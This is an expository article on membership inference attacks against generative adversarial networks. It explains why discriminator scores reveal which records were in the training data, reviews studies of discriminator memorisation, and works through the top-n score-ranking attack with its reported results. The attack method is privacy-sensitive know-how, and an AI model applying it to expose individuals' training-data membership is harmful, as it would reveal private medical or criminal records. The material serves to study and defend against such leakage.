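# Attacks on GANs that use the discriminator as an oracle, and what its labels and confidence reveal

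## What a discriminator's output means

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning system that makes synthetic data, such as invented patient records or faces of people who do not exist, that resembles a collection of real examples. It consists of two neural networks. The *generator* turns random noise into synthetic examples. The *discriminator* gives each real or synthetic example a *score*, where higher means more likely real. *Generative Adversarial Nets*, by Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, introduced the design in 2014.

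Developers often train GANs on private data, including medical images and health records, and the fact that a person's record is in the training set can itself be private. *LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a face generator trained on a database of criminals. Anyone who can show that a photograph was in the training set has exposed that person's criminal history. A regulator could also use the same test to check whether a company trained on records it had no legal basis to use.

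The discriminator is an obvious place to look for such evidence because it processed the private examples directly. An attacker who submits examples to it and reads its outputs is using it as an *oracle*, a model that is queried whether or not its internals are visible. What the outputs reveal depends on what the score measures, which follows from how the generator and discriminator train.

### How the two networks train

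Training alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the generator. To update the discriminator D, the training program draws a small batch of real examples and a batch of noise vectors z, which are lists of random numbers. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) used 128 numbers in each vector. The generator G converts each z into a synthetic example G(z). The discriminator takes each example x, real or synthetic, and outputs a probability D(x) that it is real. The program compares these outputs with the true labels and adjusts the discriminator's weights so that the real examples score a little higher and the synthetic ones a little lower.

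To update the generator, the program samples only noise, passes G(z) through the discriminator, and adjusts the generator's weights so that its outputs score higher. The discriminator's weights stay fixed during this step.

Both updates act on a single quantity, which the discriminator's updates raise and the generator's updates lower:

min over G, max over D:  E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here E averages over real examples in the first term and over noise in the second, and the logarithms are natural. Suppose the discriminator outputs 0.9 for a real photograph and 0.2 for a synthetic one. The pair contributes log 0.9 + log 0.8, about −0.33. Outputs of 0.5 for both would contribute about −1.39, so the discriminator's updates, which raise the total, favour the first pair. The generator's updates lower the total, which they can do only by raising the 0.2.

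Real examples appear only in the first term of the GAN objective, which does not involve the generator, so the generator's weights never respond to a real example directly. The generator learns about the training set only through the direction in which the discriminator's score rises around each synthetic example. Later designs keep this arrangement. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) describes a training procedure that alternates five discriminator updates, each with real data, with one generator update that takes only noise as input.

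The discriminator first computes an unbounded number, the *logit*, which a sigmoid function converts to a probability between 0 and 1. *Geometric GAN* (Lim and Ye, 2017) shows that a synthetic example moves the generator's weights in proportion to D(G(z)), so the generator barely changes if a good discriminator gives a synthetic image only 0.01. To avoid this, Goodfellow and colleagues advised training the generator to raise log D(G(z)) instead, which makes the factor 0.99 at the same point. Most developers do this. The discriminator's objective stays the same, and so does the meaning of its output.

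### The ideal output is a density ratio

Hold the generator fixed and ask which discriminator would do best against it. Write p_data(x) for the probability density of real data at x, and p_g(x) for the density of the generator's output there. The objective is then the integral, over all possible x, of

p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x))

If D may be any function whatever, its value at one x places no limit on its value at another, and one can maximise the expression point by point. Call the two densities a and b and the output y. The derivative of a log y + b log(1 − y) is a/y − b/(1 − y), which is zero when y = a/(a + b). The second derivative is negative everywhere between 0 and 1, so this is the maximum. That gives the result of Goodfellow and colleagues:

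D∗(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

Dividing D∗(x) by 1 − D∗(x) leaves p_data(x)/p_g(x), and the logarithm of those odds is exactly the logit. Miyato and colleagues write it as

f∗(x) = log p_data(x) − log p_g(x)

Take a point where the real data has density 0.03 and the generator has density 0.01. The ideal discriminator outputs 0.03/0.04 = 0.75, and its logit is log 3, about 1.10. At a much rarer kind of image, with densities 0.0003 and 0.0001, the output is again 0.75. So a high score does not mark an example as typical of the real data. It marks a place that the generator covers too thinly. If further training raised the generator's density at the first point from 0.01 to 0.03, the score there would fall to 0.5 although nothing about the image or the real data had changed. A generator that matched the real data perfectly would bring every score to 0.5 and every logit to 0. (The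 output is also a probability only on the assumption that real and synthetic examples are equally common, as they are in the training batches.)

A *label*, "real" or "fake", comes from applying a threshold to the score. The natural threshold for a probability is 0.5, which is the same as a logit of 0. With this threshold, an ideal discriminator labels a sample "real" wherever the real density exceeds the generator's. Thresholding discards most of the information in the score. For example, a real density of 0.03 and a generator density of 0.0001 give a logit of about 5.7, five times the logit in the earlier example, but the label is "real" in both cases. Converting a logit to a probability loses nothing in principle, because the sigmoid preserves order. Rounding the probability can still lose information, since logits of 10 and 12 both give 1.0000 to four decimal places.

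The formula for D∗ does not depend on whether x was in the training set. A training photograph and a new photograph with the same density ratio would receive the same score, so an attacker could not tell from the scores which one was in the training set. Attacks on the discriminator rely on the large difference between this ideal and the networks that people actually train. Miyato and colleagues note that in high-dimensional data the discriminator's estimate of the density ratio is often inaccurate and unstable, and that when real and synthetic data do not overlap at all, some discriminator can separate them perfectly. According to *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), the proof that training settles at its equilibrium also does not apply to deep networks, because it assumes that each update can change the generator and discriminator functions directly, whereas real updates change the networks' weights.

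### Scores that are not probabilities

Many later GANs have no probability at the end. In a Wasserstein GAN the discriminator estimates a distance between the real and synthetic distributions, namely the least average distance over which one would have to move probability mass to turn one into the other. Its updates maximise

E[D(x)] − E[D(G(z))]

over functions that are 1-Lipschitz, meaning that the outputs for two inputs never differ by more than the distance between the inputs. Gulrajani and colleagues explain that the network goes by the name of *critic* because its training is not training to classify.

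*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a one-dimensional example in which all the real data are at 0 and all the synthetic data are at some positive t. The critic f(x) = −x is then optimal. It gives real data 0 and synthetic data −t, and the gap of t is the distance between them. But f(x) = 100 − x has the same gap and is just as good. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) notes that only differences between a critic's values matter, and that a single score of −3 has no meaning by itself. An attacker can still rank candidates by such scores, but turning them into labels requires a threshold from somewhere else, since zero is not a boundary between real and fake.

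Lim and Ye's hinge loss also leaves the score unbounded. The discriminator's loss is max(0, 1 − D(x)) on a real example and max(0, 1 + D(G(z))) on a synthetic one, so a real example that scores above 1 no longer contributes. If the real density at a point is 0.03 and the synthetic density is 0.01, the expected loss for an output y between −1 and 1 is 0.03(1 − y) + 0.01(1 + y), or 0.04 − 0.02y, which is lowest at y = 1. An ideal discriminator therefore outputs 1 for any ratio of real to synthetic density above 1, and −1 for any ratio below 1. Its score carries no more information than a label, since density ratios of 3 and 300 produce the same output. Trained networks do produce a spread of values, but it would be a mistake to read them as log density ratios.

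*The relativistic discriminator* (2018) describes a smaller variation, in which training compares each real example's raw score with the average raw score of synthetic examples, and each synthetic example's raw score with the average for real ones. This doesn't change how to read the output when ranking a list of real candidates, because subtracting the same average from every score leaves their order unchanged.

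BEGAN, short for boundary equilibrium GAN (Berthelot, Schumm and Metz, 2017), departs furthest from the original. Its discriminator is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The discriminator's output is therefore an image, and its score is the reconstruction error, the pixel-by-pixel difference between the input and the output. Training lowers this error on real images and, with a weight that varies during the run, raises it on synthetic ones. But the training rule also holds the average error on synthetic images at a fixed fraction γ, between 0 and 1, of the average error on real images. Real images therefore have the higher error on average, twice as high at γ = 0.5, which makes the error a poor guide to whether an image is real. It may still help in comparing one real image with another, since an unusually low error could mean that the image was used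 in training. An attacker who wants higher scores to indicate membership would flip the error's sign.

Conditional GANs, introduced in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), generate an example of a requested class, such as "dog". Their discriminator usually takes this class label as a second input, which is separate from the "real" or "fake" label it assigns. Its score D(x, y) then depends on both the example x and the class label y. A real photograph of a dog can score low if it is paired with the class label "cat", so the attacker has to know or guess the right class for every candidate.

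Other conditional designs make the discriminator predict the class as well. In *cGANs with Multi-Hinge Loss* (2019), an auxiliary classifier produces one score per class, and training penalises it unless the correct class's score exceeds every other score by at least 1. An attacker who can read these class scores has evidence beyond the real-or-fake score.

### Membership inference and levels of access

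An example in the target model's training set is a *member*, and any other example is a *non-member*. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2021) defines *membership inference* as deciding whether an exact input x was in a trained model's training set, given x and access to the model. The attacker already has x and learns only one bit, whether x is a member. The attack does not reconstruct any data.

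*GAN-Leaks* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2020) defines the attack as a function that takes x and whatever the model's owner has released, and returns 1 for "member" or 0 for "non-member". The best possible attacker would compute the probability that x is a member, given x and the model, and return 1 when that probability is at least one half. Nobody can compute that probability, so real attacks use a number that should rise and fall with it, such as the discriminator's score.

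Membership inference was studied on ordinary classifiers before GANs, and much of that work carries over because a discriminator is a two-way classifier. With a discriminator, however, the attacker's candidates are normally all real, so the correct label is "real" for members and non-members alike, and the attacker has to judge membership by how high the score is. Hu and colleagues sort black-box attacks on classifiers by how much of the output the attacker receives, from every confidence score down to the predicted label alone. They consider the label-only attack the most dangerous because it needs the least information.

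With a GAN it also matters which of the two networks the attacker can reach. Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels, and "latent code" in their terms is the noise vector z:

| Level of access | Latent code | Generator | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full black-box | Hidden | Samples only | No access |
| Partial black-box | Known to the attacker | Input and output only | No access |
| White-box generator | Known to the attacker | Weights visible | No access |
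| Accessible discriminator (full model) | Known to the attacker | Weights visible | Weights visible |

At the lowest level of access, the attacker passively collects synthetic samples. An attacker who knows the latent code can search for the noise that most closely reproduces a given candidate, and having the generator's weights makes that search faster and more exact. Only at the highest level can the attacker run the candidate through the discriminator and read the score.

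Padariya, Taherkhani and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Generative Models*, also count an attacker who holds part of the real training data as partial black-box, although this describes the attacker's outside knowledge rather than their access to the model. The four levels leave out a discriminator that answers queries while its weights stay hidden. Hayes and colleagues call their attack on the discriminator white-box because it assumes that the whole model has leaked, but the attack uses only the discriminator's scores, so access to an oracle would be enough.

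### Measuring an attack

Researchers test an attack on candidates whose membership they know, without giving the attack that information, and count its successes. Hayes and colleagues use a set with n members and m non-members. The attack ranks all the candidates by score and labels the top n as members, which assumes that the attacker knows the size of the training set. Hayes and colleagues then measure the share of those n that are members. Because the set contains n members, this is also the share of all members that the attack finds.

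The accuracy expected from random guessing depends on the proportion of members among the candidates. In one experiment, researchers trained a GAN on 1,323 of the 13,233 photographs in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of faces, and attacked it using their own discriminator, trained on the GAN's samples. The attack picked 1,323 photographs as likely members, and 40% of them, about 529, were members. Random picks would be right 10% of the time, finding about 132 members, so the baseline here is 10% rather than the 50% of a coin toss. The attack's other 794 picks were 6.7% of the 11,910 non-members, so a member was six times as likely as a non-member to be picked.

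Hayes and colleagues call this share "accuracy", but the word usually means the proportion of all candidates that an attack classifies correctly. By that measure, the same attack scores 88%, while the useless rule of labelling every candidate a non-member scores 90%.

Two rates do not depend on the mix of members and non-members. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of members that an attack calls members, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of non-members that it calls members. In the experiment above they were 40% and 6.7%. Lowering the threshold raises both. Chen and colleagues report the *AUC*, which is the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, with ties counting half. If three members score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three non-members score 0.8, 0.3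 and 0.2, the member scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

An AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that no attacker would use. Suppose 1,000 of a million people are members. An attack with the rates from the face experiment would correctly flag 400 members but also flag 66,600 non-members, so fewer than 1% of the people flagged would be members. For an attacker who needs to be believed, the useful figure is the *TPR at a low FPR*, which is the share of members the attack catches when the false positive rate is fixed at, say, 0.1%.

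Attacks with equal AUC can differ greatly on this measure. If an attack scores a tenth of the members above every non-member but cannot tell the remaining members from non-members, its AUC is 0.55, close to guessing, yet it catches about 10% of the members at an FPR of 0.1%. Another attack's scores might follow the same bell curve for both groups, with the members' curve shifted toward higher scores just enough to give an AUC of 0.55. That attack catches about 0.2% of the members at the same FPR.

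## Why training examples can receive higher scores

Real discriminators often score training examples higher than other real examples, sometimes by a wide margin. This happens because developers train them on a finite set of real examples, and the best discriminator for that set differs from the ideal one for the underlying distribution. The ideal discriminator's scores depend only on the densities of real and synthetic data, so they reveal nothing about membership.

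### What a finite training set changes

In practice the averages in the GAN objective run over n training examples x₁ … xₙ and m synthetic examples y₁ … yₘ:

(1/n) Σ log D(xᵢ) + (1/m) Σ log(1 − D(yⱼ))

Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019), in *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, show that with probability 1 the two lists have no example in common, however close the generator's distribution is to the real one. The ideal discriminator gives intermediate scores because it has to balance real data against synthetic data at the same point, and this trade-off disappears when the lists don't overlap. Each log D(xᵢ) is largest when D(xᵢ) = 1, each log(1 − D(yⱼ)) is largest when D(yⱼ) = 0, and a flexible enough function can satisfy all of these conditions at once. So even against a perfect generator, where the ideal discriminator gives every example 0.5, the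 best discriminator for the two lists gives every training example 1 and every synthetic example 0.

An unseen real photograph appears in neither sum, so the objective has the same value whatever score D gives it. That score depends on how the network interpolates between the examples it trained on. Training examples return unchanged on every pass through the data, but the synthetic examples are new in every batch, and over a long run they spread across the whole region that the generator covers. With an endless supply of them, the best discriminator would give 1 to the n training examples and 0 to everything else in that region. If the generator is good, most unseen real photographs lie in that region too, so one would expect them to score like synthetic images. Thanh-Tung and colleagues similarly argue that, because convincing synthetic images are still labelled "fake", a discriminator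 that fits those labels closely will misclassify new real data.

Thanh-Tung and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer can separate the two lists using a number of parameters proportional to d(m + n), where d is the number of values in one example and m and n are the lengths of the lists. For the 50,000 small colour images of the CIFAR-10 collection and as many synthetic ones, d(m + n) is 3,072 × 100,000, or about 307 million. That is comparable to the size of discriminators used in practice, and deep networks can separate the lists with far fewer parameters. The proof shows only that such a network exists. Training may never find it, particularly because the generator keeps changing, so how well real discriminators separate the lists has to be measured.

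### The train-test gap

The usual measure is the *train-test gap*, the discriminator's average score on members minus its average score on unseen real examples:

gap = E[D(x_train)] − E[D(x_test)]

*Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack* (Shateri, Messina and colleagues, 2023) uses this form or the same difference in log D. For an ideal discriminator, the expected gap is zero because members and unseen examples come from the same distribution. The ranking attack of Hayes and colleagues exploits a positive gap.

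The gap is a difference between averages, so it does not show how well the scores separate the two groups. Suppose members have an average logit of 1.5 and unseen examples 0.9, a gap of 0.6, and the logits in each group follow a bell curve. If each group has a standard deviation of 0.2, the averages are three standard deviations apart and the groups overlap little, but if it is 1.2, the averages are half a standard deviation apart and the groups mostly coincide. To measure this overlap, Shateri and colleagues add the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 0 when two distributions have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. It is 0.32 in the first case and 0.97 in the second.

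They also tracked the discriminator's scores in a GAN they trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In the first passes through the data, training and test digits both scored high and synthetic digits scored very low. By the hundredth pass, the generator had improved and all three groups scored about the same, as the theory of the ideal discriminator predicts. Several hundred passes later, the training digits' scores had risen again, but the test digits scored low, as did the synthetic ones.

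### Memorisation in BigGAN

Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) ran a much larger test in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, which introduced BigGAN, at the time the best GAN for generating images of a requested class. They trained it on ImageNet, a collection of well over a million labelled photographs, and noticed that the discriminator's loss fell almost to zero before training collapsed. They suspected memorisation, so they took discriminators from before the collapse and counted how many of ImageNet's training and validation images each one labelled "real". The discriminators consistently gave that label to more than 98% of the training images, but to only 50% to 55% of the validation images, which are also real photographs. This held for every form of regularisation they tried.

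Brock and colleagues did not regard this as a defect, because they see the discriminator's role as "not explicitly to generalize, but to distill the training data" and to give the generator a useful signal. Their other experiments support this view, at least for image quality. Shrinking the discriminator or adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduces its capacity to memorise, but both changes made training worse. A penalty on the discriminator's gradients stopped the collapse but lowered the Inception Score, a standard measure of image quality, by 20% to 45%. A developer who cares only about the images therefore has little reason to remove the gap.

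Memorisation may still harm training. BigGAN uses the hinge loss, under which a real example that already scores above 1 stops contributing to the loss. Brock and colleagues suggest that once the discriminator has memorised the training set, only synthetic examples still change its weights. These push scores down until the discriminator misclassifies many real examples, which triggers a sudden correction. This would explain the spikes they saw in the discriminator's weights, but fixes based on this explanation did not work.

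### Drifting scores and two measures of overfitting

In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) trained StyleGAN2, a widely used image generator, on subsets of different sizes from FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 portrait photographs. Every run began the same way, but the images eventually stopped improving and got worse, sooner when there was less data. The discriminator's scores for real and generated images overlapped at first and then drifted apart, while its scores for real images held out for validation moved towards those of the generated images. In *Deceive D*, Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021) found that the scores diverged much faster when they trained on 7,000 of the same portraits than on all 70,000. Late in training on the smaller set, the discriminator could classify all its real and generated inputs correctly with high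 confidence.

Karras and colleagues turned these observations into two measures, both meant to be 0 with no overfitting and 1 with complete overfitting:

r_v = (E[D_train] − E[D_validation]) / (E[D_train] − E[D_generated])

r_t = E[sign(D_train)]

Here D is the logit, and the averages run over four consecutive batches, 256 images in all. The numerator of r_v is the gap between the average logits of training and validation images, and the denominator is the gap between those of training and generated images. If training images average 2.0, validation images −1.0 and generated images −2.0, then r_v is 0.75, meaning the validation average lies three quarters of the way from the training average to the generated one. If validation images averaged 1.9 instead, r_v would be 0.025.

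r_t is the average score across training images, where an image scores +1 if its logit is positive and −1 if it is negative. With 230 positive and 26 negative logits, r_t is 204/256, or about 0.80. This is the positive share minus the negative share, although Karras and colleagues describe r_t as an estimate of the portion of training images with positive outputs. To reduce overfitting, they distorted images during training and used a target r_t of 0.6 to decide how heavily to do so. That target corresponds to 80% positive logits. The 98% in BigGAN's test would give an r_t of 0.96.

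Computing r_t doesn't require a validation set, which a developer with few images can hardly spare images for. But without one, a high r_t can mean either that the discriminator has memorised its data or that it faces a poor generator. In the first passes of the MNIST run, nearly all the training digits scored high, so r_t would have been close to 1. The test digits scored just as high, so r_v would have been close to 0, and the scores would have revealed almost nothing about membership.

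### A study that found small gaps

The main evidence on the other side comes from Adlam, Weill and Kapoor (2019), in *Investigating Under and Overfitting in Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks*. They trained Wasserstein GANs on half of the training images in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and held out 10,000 test images. Besides the original discriminator, which guides the generator, they trained two others. They trained an *auxiliary* discriminator alongside the original, on the same images and with the same loss, but never passed its gradients to the generator. They trained an *independent* discriminator afterwards, on the finished generator's samples. For each discriminator, they compared the average score of synthetic images with that of training images, and then with that of test images.

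Most of the differences between training and test results were small, and Adlam and colleagues concluded that neither the generator nor the discriminator overfitted. That conclusion depends partly on their definition, which counts a discriminator as overfitting only if its results on unseen data get worse as its results on the training data improve. The original discriminator's results on CIFAR-10 test images had little room to get worse, because its scores separated those images from synthetic ones no better than a random discriminator's would. The gap between its training and test results appeared to widen as the network grew, and Adlam and colleagues write that it "completely fails to generalize" to the test set. They saw the same behaviour on CIFAR-100, but on CelebA the gap stayed roughly constant as they enlarged the network. An attacker would want to query the original CIFAR-10 discriminator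 because it was the one with a consistent gap.

More surprisingly, the auxiliary discriminator had only a small gap on CIFAR-10, even though it had the same architecture, data and loss as the original. The size of the dataset and of the network therefore cannot be the whole explanation. A plausible explanation is that the generator's updates remove the general differences between real and synthetic images that the original discriminator has found, leaving it only differences peculiar to the training images. The auxiliary discriminator can keep using general differences because the generator is not updated to remove the ones it has found. Adlam and colleagues did not test this idea, and they call it puzzling that a generator can learn from a discriminator that fails on new data.

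### What makes the gap larger or smaller

Dataset size and training length together determine how often the discriminator sees each training image. With BigGAN's batches of 2,048 images, and counting one batch per iteration, 150,000 iterations go through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images about 240 times. Brock and colleagues also trained on 292 million images from JFT-300M, a collection internal to Google, where even 500,000 iterations amount to fewer than four passes. Training on ImageNet tended to collapse without heavy regularisation, whereas training on JFT-300M stayed stable. This fits the idea that repetition drives memorisation, although stability is only indirect evidence of it. When Karras and colleagues doubled the 70,000 portraits by mirroring them, every distortion that had helped on small datasets made the generated images worse, so overfitting was probably no longer limiting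 the generator. The ImageNet results show, however, that a million images do not prevent overfitting if training goes on long enough.

The train-test gap also depends on the discriminator's design. Shateri and colleagues trained three GANs on the same MNIST digits with discriminators of different strengths, and the gap ranged from 0.03 to 0.55. A developer may not be able to close the gap just by shrinking the network. When Karras and colleagues reduced the capacity of StyleGAN2's discriminator, the overfitting continued and the images generally got worse.

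The loss determines how far training pushes up the score of a memorised example. Under the original GAN loss, a higher logit on a training example always lowers the loss slightly, so the logit can keep rising, while the hinge loss gives no further benefit above 1. A Wasserstein discriminator is restricted to be 1-Lipschitz, so its scores for two images can differ by no more than the distance between them. In principle, this stops it from giving a training photograph a high score and a near-identical unseen photograph a low one. But portraits of two different people are far apart pixel by pixel, so their scores can still differ widely. BigGAN and the GANs of Adlam and colleagues used spectral normalisation, Miyato and colleagues' technique for enforcing such a limit, and their discriminators still failed on unseen images. The Wasserstein loss therefore does not explain the small gaps in the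 2019 study, which owe more to the study's definition of overfitting and its use of discriminators that never guided the generator.

Recent papers treat discriminator overfitting on small datasets as an established problem. De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025) survey the field in *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* and attribute poor or collapsed models to this overfitting. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) gives the same diagnosis and lists remedies, including adjusting the discriminator's capacity during training. *Consistency-Regularized GAN for Few-Shot SAR Target Recognition* (2026), which concerns radar images, also describes the discriminator as prone to memorising its training set. These statements mostly rest on experiments from 2020 and 2021, so they reflect agreement more than new measurements.

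The remedies for overfitting don't always work. Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for GAN Training*, used 1,000 FFHQ portraits and found that StyleGAN2's discriminator still did poorly on validation images, even with the distortions that Karras and colleagues had introduced. A discriminator built on the frozen features of a pretrained vision network did better. Discriminators in newer systems also overfit. *Revisiting Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a GAN loss to convert diffusion models, which normally produce an image by removing noise over many steps, into generators that need a single step. Distorting the images gave poor results in this setting, and a gradient penalty was important for preventing the discriminator from overfitting.

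### Memorising is not copying

A discriminator can memorise the training set while the generator copies none of it. Brock and colleagues searched for the training images closest to BigGAN's samples, using both raw pixels and the features of pretrained classifiers, and the closest matches were visibly different pictures. In *Stop Throwing Away Discriminators! Re-using Adversaries for Test-Time Training*, Valvano, Leo and Tsaftaris (2021) studied networks that outline parts of the heart in medical scans. They note that memorisation can happen in the discriminator alone. One end state they describe is a discriminator that labels memorised outlines "real" and everything else "fake".

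A discriminator can give a training photograph a high score without pulling the generator towards it. If the score is high only in the photograph's immediate surroundings, it creates no slope around synthetic examples elsewhere, so the generator has no direction to follow. But Thanh-Tung and colleagues show that if a synthetic example approaches a training example while their scores stay a fixed amount apart, the slope between them grows without limit. The generator's next update may then pull many samples towards that one training example.

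To measure copying, Shateri and colleagues divide the average distance from a test image to its nearest training image by the average distance from a synthetic image to its nearest training image. They read a result above 1 as memorisation by the generator, since it means that synthetic images lie closer to the training set than new real images do. Their three MNIST models gave these results:

| Discriminator | Train-test gap | Overlap of member and test scores | Copying measure |
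|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.18 |
| Strong | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Mild | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

The model with the strong discriminator has a clear train-test gap and no sign of copying. Even the 1.18 in the first row is weak evidence of copying, because a generator that produces only very typical images will lie close to training images without having copied any. Majhi and Bagchi (2026) demonstrate this problem in *The Null Is the Hard Part* for another test based on distances to the training set. They drew real data from a bell curve in ten dimensions and synthetic data from a narrower one, without using the training points. The test still reported strong evidence of copying. Their alternative test randomly reshuffles which real examples count as training examples and checks whether the true assignment stands out. In this case it did not.

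Majhi and Bagchi examined thirteen GANs and variational autoencoders, another kind of generative network, trained on 50 to 50,000 images. None produced a near-duplicate of a training image. Samples from three of the models were still closest to training images more often than chance would explain, so those models had overfitted without copying training images. A search for copied images can therefore find nothing even when the discriminator labels almost every training image "real" but only about half of the unseen ones, as BigGAN's does.

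## Membership inference by ranking the discriminator's scores

The simplest attack on a discriminator uses the gap between its scores on training and test data to list suspected members. Hayes and colleagues proposed it in the first study of membership inference against generative models, posted in 2017 and published in 2019. The attacker trains nothing and only has to run each candidate through the discriminator once.

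### The top-n rule

The attacker runs m + n candidates, n of which are members, through the discriminator and predicts that the n highest-scoring candidates are the members.

The attacker needs the discriminator, a pool of candidate examples, and n, the size of the training set. Hayes and colleagues imagine that the discriminator leaks in a data breach, or that a company trains the model in the cloud and then compresses it to run on phones. Developers often publish the size of their training set, so n may be easy to find. The pool is harder to get because it has to contain the training examples. Shateri and colleagues note that most attacks on GANs assume a pool that includes the whole training set. An attacker would have such a pool if, for example, they had a copy of a hospital's full patient database and wanted to know which patients' scans went into a model.

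Suppose a developer trained a GAN on four of these ten photographs, and the attacker knows that n = 4:

| Photograph | Score | Actually a member? | Attacker's call |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | Yes | Member |
| B | 0.94 | Yes | Member |
| C | 0.91 | No | Member |
| D | 0.88 | Yes | Member |
| E | 0.71 | No | Non-member |
| F | 0.66 | Yes | Non-member |
| G | 0.52 | No | Non-member |
| H | 0.40 | No | Non-member |
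| I | 0.35 | No | Non-member |
| J | 0.12 | No | Non-member |

Three of the four picks are members, so the *hit rate* (which Hayes and colleagues call "accuracy") is 75%. Random picks would have an expected hit rate of n/(m + n), which is 40% here. The attacker wrongly picked C and missed F. Errors under this rule always come in such pairs, because each non-member picked takes a member's place.

A wrong value of n does limited damage in this example. An attacker who thought n was 2 would pick only A and B, both members. One who thought it was 6 would add E and F, and the hit rate would fall to 67%.

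### Replacing n with a threshold

The top-n rule fails when the pool does not contain the whole training set. If a developer trained on 1,323 faces and the attacker has 200 candidates, the top 1,323 includes all 200. An attacker with a single photograph has nothing to rank. In these cases the attacker can choose a threshold τ and call x a member if D(x) is above it.

Hayes and colleagues suggest such a minimum score for an attacker who does not know n. They base this on attacks that had to use a substitute discriminator, where the top fifth of the picks had the highest share of members and the share fell further down the list. A stricter threshold should therefore give fewer but more reliable predictions.

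The threshold of 0.5 that separates "real" from "fake" is a poor choice. In the example, it would flag seven photographs, three of them non-members. For attacks on classifiers, *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) describes choosing the threshold τ from the model's outputs on random or synthetic inputs, which stand in for non-members. For instance, τ could be the cutoff for the top 10% of those outputs. Synthetic inputs would be unsuitable here because training lowers the discriminator's scores on them, so the threshold could end up too low. Real photographs taken after the developer released the model would be better, because they cannot be members. If one in a hundred of them scores above 0.92, τ = 0.92 gives a false positive rate of about 1%, provided these photographs resemble the non-members among the candidates. In the example,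 this threshold picks A and B.

An attacker can also find a threshold by training *shadow models*, copies of the target's design, on data of known membership to learn how scores behave. Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues (2025), in *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models*, trained 20 of them on MNIST digits and fitted a membership classifier to their discriminators' logits. Against an ordinary GAN, this classifier flagged 88% of members and 39% of non-members. In a pool where one candidate in ten is a member, only about a fifth of the flagged digits would be members.

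### Results on faces, objects and retinal scans

Hayes and colleagues attacked three kinds of GAN. DCGAN is an early design built from convolutional networks, which were then standard for images. DCGAN+VAE combines it with a variational autoencoder, and BEGAN uses a discriminator that rebuilds its input. They trained each on a random tenth of Labeled Faces in the Wild and on a random tenth of CIFAR-10, and used the rest of each dataset as non-members.

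They also trained a DCGAN on retinal scans from a collection of 88,702, each graded from 0 to 4 for diabetic retinopathy, a leading cause of blindness. They used only the scans with grades 2 to 4, which are 19.7% of the collection.

| Data | Members among candidates | Guessing | DCGAN | DCGAN+VAE | BEGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 1,323 of 13,233 | 10% | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6,000 of 60,000 | 10% | 100% | 80% | 19% |
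| Retinal scans | About 17,500 of 88,702 | 20% | 95% | Not tested | Not tested |

A hit rate of 100% on the faces means that all 1,323 members scored higher than every one of the 11,910 other photographs.

These are the best results from each run, and they came only after long training. Hayes and colleagues repeated the attack after successive epochs, where one epoch is a full pass through the training set. On the random tenth of the faces, the attack on DCGAN and DCGAN+VAE was perfect by epoch 250. In a separate test, where they trained on all the photographs of the ten people who appear most often, the hit rate was 80% at epoch 100 and reached 97% to 98% by epoch 400.

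The change was most abrupt for DCGAN+VAE on CIFAR-10, where the hit rate stayed between 10% and 20% until about epoch 250 and then climbed to 80% by epoch 400. Stopping training early would have limited the attack's success, but Hayes and colleagues found that the generated images improved as the hit rate rose.

BEGAN leaked much less. The 19% on CIFAR-10 means 1,140 of the 6,000 picks were members, compared with 600 expected by chance. Hayes and colleagues conclude that BEGAN produces good images without overfitting, at least on CIFAR-10. Its unusual score, a reconstruction error, may also partly explain the result. The error depends heavily on how much detail an image contains, and this variation could hide a small difference between members and non-members.

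### What the near-perfect results depend on

Hayes and colleagues report hit rates near 100% regardless of what share of a collection they trained on, but the collections were small. The largest training set in these tests had about 17,500 images, compared with 70,000 portraits in FFHQ and more than a million photographs in ImageNet.

Chen and colleagues tested the same attack on other data and measured its AUC, for which guessing gives 0.5. Against a Wasserstein GAN trained on intensive-care records, the AUC was 1.00 with up to 2,048 patients in the training set and 0.98 with 8,192. More training data weakened the attack much more against medGAN, a GAN designed for patient records, where the AUC fell from 1.00 with 64 patients to 0.73 with 8,192.

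The age of the architectures is less of an objection than it seems, because the attack also worked on a GAN that made more realistic images. Chen and colleagues criticised the poor quality of the faces that Hayes and colleagues had generated, and trained four GANs on 20,000 CelebA photographs to get better ones. PGGAN made the most realistic images, but its discriminator did not reveal less about membership than DCGAN's. The AUC was 0.91 for PGGAN and 0.83 for DCGAN. None of these designs is recent. BigGAN's discriminator is better evidence for large models, although Brock and colleagues counted its labels and did not rank its scores.

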